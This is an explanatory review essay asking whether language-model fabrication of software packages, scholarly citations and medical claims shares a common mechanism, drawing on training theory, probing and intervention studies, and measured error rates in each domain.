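# Whether fabrication in code, citations and medical advice shares one mechanism

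## What would count as one mechanism?

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce specific false content and present it as fact. Most researchers call this hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer word. The problem has drawn particular attention in code, where a model may invent a software package; in citations, where it may refer to a paper that does not exist; and in medical advice, where it may make a false clinical claim.

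The code example concerns packages, which are bundles of shared code that programmers install by name. Several models repeatedly recommended a Python package called "huggingface-cli" when no such package existed. Willison (2024) reports that the security researcher Bar Lanyado found the name while putting 2,500 programming questions to various models, published a harmless package under it, and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had copied the invented name into the installation instructions for one of its projects. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) still found this kind of error in all five models he tested, which came out between October 2025 and March 2026.

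*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the citation example, in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote. The medical example, from *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is "dimicillin", a drug that the researchers made up and that models describe as an antibiotic.

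All three answers are fluent, specific and wrong, so they may share a mechanism. If they do, researchers could develop a detector or a fix using package names, which anyone can check against a public registry in seconds, and then apply it to claims about drugs, which may take a pharmacist to check.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may take in as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software around it picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A package name comes out in pieces, each plausible after the one before, and no step checks whether the finished name exists. The randomness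 is also why the same question can get different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

The model calculates the probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each position. The feed-forward part consists of neurons, small formulas that each take in numbers and return one number, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, and it computes new activations for every token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated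 things, so they are hard to interpret individually. Some researchers, including Lindsey and colleagues, therefore re-express the activity as features, signals that more often match one recognisable idea, such as "Texas".

Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers inside these formulas. During pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Lindsey and colleagues show the difference with Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to no known athlete. When they ran Claude 3.5 Haiku like a base model and gave it only the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, it continued with pickleball. When they asked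 the assistant, it answered that it could find no record of him. Researchers call this kind of reply an abstention.

### Three claims in one phrase

"One mechanism" can mean that the same pressure in training produces the errors in all three areas. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none, and that post-training leaves many in place because most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Neither claim is specific to a subject area, so both should apply to errors about software packages as much as to errors about drugs.

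"One mechanism" can also mean a common computation, in which the same layers, neurons and features play the same role when the model invents a package, a reference or a clinical fact. Nobody can settle whether this happens by reading how the model was trained.

"One mechanism" can also mean a common remedy, a change to the model or its surroundings that reduces fabrication in every domain. People who deploy these systems mostly care about this claim and may not mind why the remedy works.

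Fabrication in code, citations and medical advice could arise from the same training pressure yet be produced by different computations, so a shared pressure is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Years of high blood pressure, for example, can burst a small artery in the brain, and they can also thicken and stiffen the heart muscle until the heart no longer fills properly. A brain scan that finds the bleeding doesn't show the damage to the heart, and an operation that stops the bleeding doesn't treat the heart. But a drug that lowers blood pressure protects both organs, so whether the two illnesses share a remedy depends on how early in the chain of causes a doctor intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar comparison with evolution, saying that simple training algorithms produce complicated mechanisms just as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms.

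A shared remedy also does not show that different kinds of fabrication come from the same computation. Paracetamol lowers a fever whichever infection caused it, and a program that checks every package name against the registry will stop invented packages from reaching the user however the model produced them.

### Testing for a common pressure

If training pushes models towards guessing in the same way in every domain, errors should follow the same pattern in each, and on this theory the pattern depends on how rare a fact is in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of factual prompts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. One could test this across domains by counting how often each package, paper and drug occurs in the training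 text, plotting the error rate against that count, and comparing the curves. The theory would be hard to reconcile with a domain in which models got well-documented items wrong as often as obscure ones.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models treat invented things, which have no mentions, as an extreme case of rare things. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, keeping only those absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they compared how often eight models abstained on invented items, on rare real items (at most 15 mentions) and on common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented items correlated at 0.777 with abstention on rare items and at 0.306 with abstention on common ones. If the models differed only in general caution, the two correlations should have been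 closer. The items included medical and scientific terms and the names of events, but no software packages, so the link remains to be shown for code.

Matching curves would still be modest evidence of a shared mechanism. Almost any system that learns from examples does worse on rare cases, so two quite different computations could both show that decline.

### Testing for a common computation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict something, here whether an answer is false. They collect many answers, mark each one true or false, record the activations a₁ to aₙ that went with it, and fit a weight for each activation in a formula such as

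p(false) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b),

where b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, add a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. The few neurons that keep a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are what they call H-neurons.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false answer above a random true one. Suppose a model gives five answers, two false and three true. The probe scores the false ones 0.9 and 0.4, and the true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible false-true pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were half as large in a new domain, AUROC would still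 be 0.83, but a detector that flags scores above 0.5 would flag nothing. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can therefore fall sharply in a new domain even if the ranking stays the same.

A transfer test trains the probe in one domain and measures it in another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) is a good example. It covers six domains and five open models, and for each model it tests the probe from every domain on the answers from every domain, giving 180 pairings in total. If the score holds up in a new domain, the probe has picked up something that the domains share, but if it drops towards 0.5, the probe's signal was specific to the domain it was trained in.

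Even a probe that transfers perfectly may predict fabrication without identifying its cause. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines H-neurons and confirms that they predict errors well, and that suppressing them as a group shifts accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. Its experiments do not support the stronger claim that these particular neurons are uniquely responsible for the behaviour. Many neurons activate together, and the fitting procedure keeps only a few from each cluster, so a neuron may be selected only because its activity is correlated with that of the neurons that cause the behaviour.

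Evidence about causes comes from interventions, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. Other interventions vary in precision. Gao and colleagues multiply the activations of their H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. Mo and colleagues use activation patching, in which they copy one activation from a run on a made-up name with a real drug ending into a run on a pure nonsense name and measure how much the answer changes.

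Researchers could test for a common computation by using errors in one domain, such as invented packages, to locate a component, then suppressing it and counting invented references and false drug claims. They would need to suppress an equal number of random neurons for comparison, and to ask about real packages, papers and drugs as well, because a model that refuses every question fabricates nothing. Strong interventions are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their natural level to get an interesting effect, and Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification sometimes takes a model outside its normal working range. An effect under such conditions shows that a component can change the error rate, but is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

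Many commercial models do not expose their activations, so researchers studying them have to rely on confidence. They can ask the model to state its confidence in words, or compute it from the token probabilities or from how well repeated answers agree. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A model can have good calibration without a good AUROC, and the reverse. If it reports 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. A model that reports 99% for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. If low confidence accompanied false references but not false clinical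 claims, that would be a reason to suspect that the two arise differently.

### Testing for a common remedy

The most direct test of a common remedy is to make a fix in one domain and measure its effect in another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test within a single domain in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They made small adjustments to selected parts of three open models, using prompts that ask for package recommendations. The rate of invented packages fell by 65.4% on new prompts of the same kind, by 34.0% when the models recommended install commands, and by 12.8% when they wrote code. The fix was much less effective on the other two tasks, even though all three involve package names. A small effect in medicine would be hard to interpret without a baseline like this, since the same fix might do no better on a related coding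 task.

A model can fabricate less by answering less. Liu and colleagues found that several rival methods reduced invented packages by making the model name fewer packages of any kind. Jung and Gonen found that the unmodified models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. A fix carries over usefully to another domain only if the model still gives correct answers there.

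Retrieval gives the model documents, found by search, to answer from. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out that this leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* gives the example of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug that the reference work LiverTox grades A, meaning a well-known cause of liver injury. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded it D unaided and A when given the LiverTox text. Retrieval can help in every domain because it supplies information the model lacks, so success across domains would show little about whether fabrication has the same mechanism in each. Errors that persist when the model has the right document are more informative, because missing knowledge cannot explain them.

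### Domain and type of failure

Errors can be sorted by subject (code, citations, medicine) or by cause. One cause is missing knowledge, when the training text contained too little about the subject. Another is a false premise in the question, which the model accepts. A third is poor reasoning, when the model has the information it needs but still gets the answer wrong. Kalai and colleagues give an example of poor reasoning in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. Farquhar and colleagues separate arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from consistent errors that a model has learned from false text, and they consider it "unhelpful" to put such distinct mechanisms into one category.

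The two ways of sorting group fabrications differently. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) lists an invented drug name, a guideline that does not exist and a clinical trial that never took place, all within medicine. The trial could just as well count as a false citation.

The three examples at the start differ in type as well as in domain. The models themselves came up with "huggingface-cli". With "dimicillin", the question supplied the false name and the models accepted it. Karpathy and the paper are both real, and only the link between them is false. The type of error can make a large difference even when the subject stays the same. When Jung and Gonen asked six models whether terms and names the researchers had invented existed, the models failed to abstain in 16.2% of cases. When they asked the same models what the same items meant, which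 presupposes that the items exist, the figure was 33.4%.

A transfer test that changes both the subject and the type of error is therefore hard to interpret. Vaddi and Vaddi's general-knowledge questions are trivia, while their code questions ask whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, which requires analysis and involves no invented package. If a probe works on the trivia and fails on the code, the new subject, the new type of error, or both could be the reason. A cleaner comparison would vary only the subject. *HalluLens* (2025) contains suitable material. It combines real names into new ones for animals, plants and medicines and asks the model to describe them. Because these things don't exist, any description is a fabrication, and the false premise that they do exist is the same in every subject.

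## What do models fabricate in each domain, and how often?

### Code

In code, a model may name a package that does not exist, such as "huggingface-cli", call a function that a real package lacks, or give a real function an option that it does not accept. Python's built-in sorted function, for example, has an option called "reverse" but none called "descending", so a program that uses "descending" stops with an error. Other calls were once correct but are now out of date. The data library pandas removed DataFrame.append in 2023, so code that still calls it, as older tutorials do, now fails.

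Researchers who study code often use "hallucination" more broadly. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) include code that does not do what the user asked, and they find it hard to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes (*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*). *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) sorts errors by hand and finds that conflicts with the user's requirements are especially common. But a program that sorts a list in the wrong order has little in common with an invented reference, because the error doesn't involve naming something that doesn't exist. Invented packages are more like invented references, and a computer can count them by looking up each name.

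Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large count of fabricated package names in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code and the original task would need. They compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm, the main registries for the two languages. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries, and 205,474 of the missing names were distinct. The three OpenAI models averaged 5.2% and the open models 21.7%, so the overall figure mostly reflects open models that are now old.

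Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether the invented names were random. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none in 39%. Different models produced the same name less often, and 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model.

Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they gave were invented. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 3.59%, so this error rate seems to have improved little in two years, even as models got better at other things. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models to list them. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of those were one character away from a registered name.

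Import lines are an unreliable source of package names, because a Python package can have one name for installation and another for use. Programmers install scikit-image, for example, but write "import skimage". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import lines as fabrications. When he corrected this mistake and some smaller ones in November 2026, every model's measured fabrication rate fell by about a fifth.

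The same difficulty affects *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026), a study of the programming language Rust, whose packages are called crates. Six models given 2,794 programming tasks mentioned crates 48,494 times, and 22.23% of those mentions matched no crate on the study's list of real ones. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. But 45% of the errors were parts of Rust's standard library, such as "thread", which the models had written as if they were separate crates. Such code does not compile, but the parts it names do exist. Without these cases the rate would be about 12%.

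Most of the other names resemble real crates. About a third of them lack a hyphen that the nearest real name has, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response", and 86% are within five character edits of a real name. But five edits is a loose standard. Churilov found that the registries contain so many names that even two edits would connect 81 of his 104 shared invented names to a real one. Some of the Rust names may not come from the models. Five of the ten most frequent are "tu32", "trefcell", "thashset", "ttcplistener" and "tpoll", all real Rust types with a stray "t" in front. The program that extracted the names probably misread a tab character.

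Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in the Rust study and 4.8% in Churilov's test. Models may well know Rust less thoroughly than Python, but Churilov also excluded standard-library names, which make up almost half of the Rust errors. Zheng and colleagues found nearly the same rate in versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights (20.4% and 20.1%). Larger models usually remember more, so this also suggests that the Rust figure measures more than gaps in knowledge.

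### Citations

A false reference may describe a work that nobody wrote, or a real work with the wrong author, year or journal. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example of the first type from a paper at a leading language-technology conference. The reference credits three real researchers with an article called "AI for language learning", in a real journal, with a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, and the link leads to a different paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy is an error of the second type.

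The two types shade into each other, so researchers have to choose a boundary. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as invented if they can find no such work, or if they find a similar one but at least two key details are wrong. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses a score from 0 to 100 instead. He searched three scholarly databases for each reference and rated the closest match by the formula

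score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement,

where each part runs from 0 to 100. A reference with a score of 80 or more counts as real. One with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors gets 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, so an error like the one about Karpathy would pass.

Naser asked ten models for references in four fields and received 69,557. The share that failed his test ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, the share was 26.6% in AI and language technology, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a wider range, from 14% to 95%, across 13 models.

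Naser's high rates depend heavily on the cut-off. Of the failures, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. He had a model with web search check 75 references from this band, and it found 71 of the works. If the whole band is counted as real, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. Most of what the stricter test counts as hallucinations are therefore slightly garbled references to real works.

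At the other extreme, 6.0% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all the references, resembled no work in the databases. The share of wholly invented works is probably higher, because Naser's title score compares words, and an invented title made from a field's usual vocabulary will share words with some real title.

Invented references also seem less stable than invented package names. Naser ran his prompts three times, and 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. The package experiment instead began with false names and counted how often models repeated them. But if models repeated false references as reliably as false package names, repetition would probably be a weaker sign that a reference is real.

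### False references in published papers

Some invented references appear in published papers. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, about 1% (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had read each of those 53 papers.

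Sakai and colleagues found false references in 20 papers (0.28%) at three language-technology conferences in 2024, and in 275 (2.59%) in 2025. They regard these numbers as a minimum because they checked by hand only the references that a program had failed to match. They also warn against blaming AI use in every case, since an author can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

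In biomedicine, an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The rise coincides with the spread of language models, but the audit could not establish the cause. *Practical Neurology* lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as other possible causes. It also notes that the researchers checked how many flagged references were really false, but not how many false ones they had missed.

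The *Lancet* team may have missed a great many fake references. It found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references from 2023 to early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines 111 million references from preprint servers and the same biomedical archive, and estimates that 146,932 were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Preprints, which appear before peer review, may explain part of the gap, but a difference this large suggests that detection methods also matter.

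These audits count the reference errors that authors failed to remove, in papers where the use of AI is usually unknown, so none of them measures how often models invent references.

### Medicine

Some medical errors are false statements about the world, such as calling the made-up drug "dimicillin" an antibiotic. Others concern the patient. For example, a model that summarises a medical record may mention a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded, and a reader would have to check the record, not a textbook, to find the error. A recommendation can also be unsound when every statement behind it is true. Ibuprofen relieves pain, but advising someone with a bleeding stomach ulcer to take it is dangerous.

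Bad medical recommendations often involve no invention. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, gives examples from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in which the model overlooked patient information stated in the question or failed to draw a clinical conclusion from raw measurements. Outdated knowledge also causes errors, much as it does when models write outdated calls in code. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) scores these errors separately and reports that 13 models failed 69.2% of the test cases about outdated guidelines or treatments, compared with 76.3% of those about incorrect treatment advice. These rates come from one set of test questions and don't show how often everyday answers are wrong.

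*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) studied medical chatbots that people use in OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers versions of ChatGPT customised by outside developers. The researchers found 6,233 chatbots with a medical purpose and gave 1,500 of them an exam-style patient case, asking the same question five times. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 1, and 25.13% of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower. Human reviewers checked a subset of 300 and agreed with the automated scoring in at least 90% of cases.

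The study's score averages five qualities: consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliable citations and sound inference. A correct answer with poor citations could therefore lose marks, and five chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice. The scores therefore don't show that a quarter of the chatbots invent medical facts. They also had almost no correlation with user reviews, which may be more worrying, since users did not seem to notice the difference.

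The best physician-based figures for recent frontier models come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026). The researchers adapted 100 cases from real requests that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The researchers then collected free-text advice from 20 language models and four medical tools that search the literature, mostly in May and June 2026, and used another model to match the advice to the physicians' ratings.

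In Wu and colleagues' study, the medical advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, which can be as dangerous as false statements but are not fabrications. Wu and colleagues note that their automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Their figures are good evidence of how safe the advice is, but they don't measure how often the models fabricate.

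### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The rates for packages (5%), references (11% to 57%) and medical advice (3% to 25%) can't be compared directly because each is a share of something different, so they don't show that models are most reliable in code. If one of an answer's ten references is false, the error rate is 10% per reference and 100% per answer. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The *Lancet* audit's rate of one false reference per 24,000 over the whole period looks much lower than one affected paper in 277.

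Prompts make a large difference too. Naser also asked the models about his topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. When he did request them, every model did worse on "recent" works than on "seminal" ones. In code, Lanyado's early tests found invented packages in 24.2% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models.

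Researchers also disagree about when a package name counts as invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the rate for Python before any defence is 24.7% if standard-library names count as real and 32.3% if they don't. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), Haque, Lin and colleagues studied install commands for the language Go, where a package's name is a web address. They counted a package as invented if its address did not respond, so a real package on an offline server would have counted too. By this test, the smallest model invented 41% to 54% of packages before compression, depending on the set of prompts.

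The studies also tested different models. Naser mostly tested small, cheap versions, whereas Wu and colleagues included the strongest models available to them. A fair comparison would give the same models similar requests in all three domains and count false claims the same way.

### Names that exist and claims that hold

A difference in subject matter would complicate even such a comparison. Anyone can look up whether a package or a scholarly work exists, which is why *LLM hallucinations in the wild* uses references to study fabrication on a large scale.

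Two people who check the same registry on the same day will agree on whether a package name exists, but a name that exists may not be safe to use. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package names suggested by coding models run on a user's own computer. Half did not exist, and the other half were registered but had suspicious descriptions. The result of a check can also change. Within about six months of Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names his models invented, at least one of them with malicious code. Checking that a cited paper exists is also not enough, because the reference is still misleading if the paper does not support the claim.

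A clinical recommendation often has no such answer. It depends on the patient's other illnesses, how much risk the patient will accept, and evidence that may change, so researchers rely on expert opinion. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on whether patients need care, treats the majority vote of a group of physicians as correct. *HealMed* (2026) has graders rate inappropriate content and likely harm on five-point scales. When three physicians in Wu and colleagues' study judged how well models' advice matched particular actions, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement by the field's standards, but two people checking whether a package is on PyPI should agree more closely.

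Code and medical advice both contain claims that are easy to check and claims that are open-ended, though medical advice contains more of the open-ended ones. Checking whether a drug exists is as easy as checking whether a package does, and whether a program does what its user wanted can be a matter of judgement.

Grading errors affect the search for a common mechanism, because researchers need to know which answers are false before they can train or test a probe. Suppose that half of a set of medical answers are false and that graders mislabel one in ten of both the true and the false answers. A probe that detected every false answer perfectly would then get an AUROC of only 0.90, because each grading error would count as a probe error. A probe that did well on packages could therefore do worse on medical advice even if the signal inside the model were the same.

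## Does training push models to fabricate in all three domains?

Kalai and colleagues make the strongest case that invented packages, references and clinical claims have a common cause. They support their claim about pretraining with a mathematical proof that does not depend on the subject of the text, the design of the network, or whether the model writes one token at a time.

### From judging statements to writing them

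The proof links writing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true, a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". They show that any language model can be used as a judge, and that a well-trained base model that judges badly must also write false statements. Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes, and the link lets them apply those findings to fabrication.

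A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 365 possible answers, 364 of them wrong. Half the statements in the judging test are true, and the other half give a wrong date picked at random. A language model used as the judge counts as judging a date true if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, and false otherwise.

The proof gives a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

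error rate ≥ 2J − V/E − δ.

J is the share of statements in the test that the model misclassifies. V is the number of acceptable answers to a prompt, including "I don't know", and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. If these numbers vary between prompts, V is the largest and E the smallest. The cut-off for classifying an answer as true is 1/E. δ measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's own answers lie above the cut-off and how often answers in real text do.

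Suppose the training text gives no clue to the birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off, so the model classifies every date as false. That is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so J is 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. If the right date is the only acceptable answer, the minimum error rate is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

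The factor of 2 arises because each kind of misjudgement adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. When the model judges a wrong answer true, it gives that answer a probability above 1/E. The same answer has a weight of only 1/(2E) in the test, because half the test's statements are spread over the E wrong answers. When the model judges right answers false, the argument relies on calibration, which requires answers below the 1/E cut-off to be as common in the model's output as in real text, where all of them are correct. The model gives each correct answer below the cut-off a probability of at most 1/E, so correct answers can make up only a small part of that share, and wrong answers must make up the rest.

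Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the answers above the cut-off, scaling all those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions of the training text, and training keeps making such improvements as long as it can find them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

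A badly calibrated model can avoid all errors. One that always answers "I don't know" never states anything false, and neither does a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. In a summary for OpenAI, they add that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some real questions are impossible to answer.

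The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that every plausible answer is either acceptable or wrong, and that the prompts in training resemble those in use. Real training text contains many errors, and users ask questions that don't appear in it. Kalai and colleagues expect these differences to raise error rates above the proof's minimum.

### The singleton rate

Nobody knows J for a real training set, so the general formula is hard to use. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues instead use the singleton rate, s, which can be calculated by counting. A singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know" responses. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

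The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species she saw only once. If one sighting is picked at random, there is a 20% chance that its species does not appear among the other 999. The next bird therefore has about a 20% chance of being a species she has not yet recorded.

Similarly, if 200 of 1,000 factual prompts in the training data occur only once, about 20% of further prompts from the same source will require facts absent from that data. Nearly all of the model's guesses at these will be wrong, so its error rate should be at least about 20%. A calibrated base model does not avoid these errors by abstaining, because it outputs "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in the training text.

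This argument guarantees errors only about facts that never appeared in training. A model may well remember a birthday it saw once. Singletons matter because they show how many other facts are missing.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 in 2/E stands for the two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance in which examples the training data include. When N is 1,000, this term is about 2.4, which puts the minimum below zero, so there is no guaranteed error rate and the 20% remains an estimate. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 0.015. For birthdays, 2/E is 0.005, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, minus δ.

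Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the theorem without prompts or abstentions. They also described a calibrated model that repeats memorised facts and sometimes picks an unseen statement at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Another form avoids this problem by assuming that all unseen facts have the same expected probability.

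### How well the theorem fits each domain

References come closest to the arbitrary facts in the theorem. You can seldom tell from a paper's title who wrote it, and nothing in its content determines the page numbers, so a model that has not seen these details can only guess. The singleton theorem also requires each prompt to have exactly one right answer besides "I don't know". "Who wrote this paper?" meets that requirement, but a request for five papers on a topic, as used in many citation studies, has many right answers. The general bound still applies to such requests because wrong references vastly outnumber right ones, but counting singletons no longer gives the minimum error rate.

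Kalai and colleagues count an answer as wrong if any part of it is false, so longer lists also have a higher error rate. If each of ten references had an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of such lists would contain at least one false reference.

Package names are less arbitrary. Programmers often name a package after the command it provides or the library it extends, so a model can sometimes guess the name of a package it has never seen. "huggingface-cli" is a natural guess because it is the name of a real command, but the package that provides it is called "huggingface_hub".

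Guesses like this conflict with the 2023 theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model would have almost no chance of guessing correctly, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates with a moderate chance of being true. If the candidates a model picks have an average probability γ of being true, it will make γ/(1 − γ) correct guesses for every false one. For instance, if one in four plausible package names existed, a model that guessed among them would give one real name for every three invented ones.

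Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea in materials science and genetics. They trained models on datasets with different singleton rates (the share of facts that appear only once), then asked for chemical formulas and DNA changes that appeared only after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with higher singleton rates got more of these right. So in a field with patterns, a high singleton rate can come with more correct guesses as well as more room for false ones.

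The patterns may also explain why invented package names recur. In the theorem's simplest case, a model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible dates. DeepSeek-V3 did give three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. By contrast, many prompts in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment produced the same invented package name in every rerun. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so it is consistent with this repetition but does not predict it.

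Models can infer many clinical facts too. A model that has read little about a rarely used beta blocker, a type of heart drug, can infer from the drug's class that it slows the heart, but it probably can't infer the right dose. The same kind of inference goes wrong with "dimicillin", which shares its ending with penicillin.

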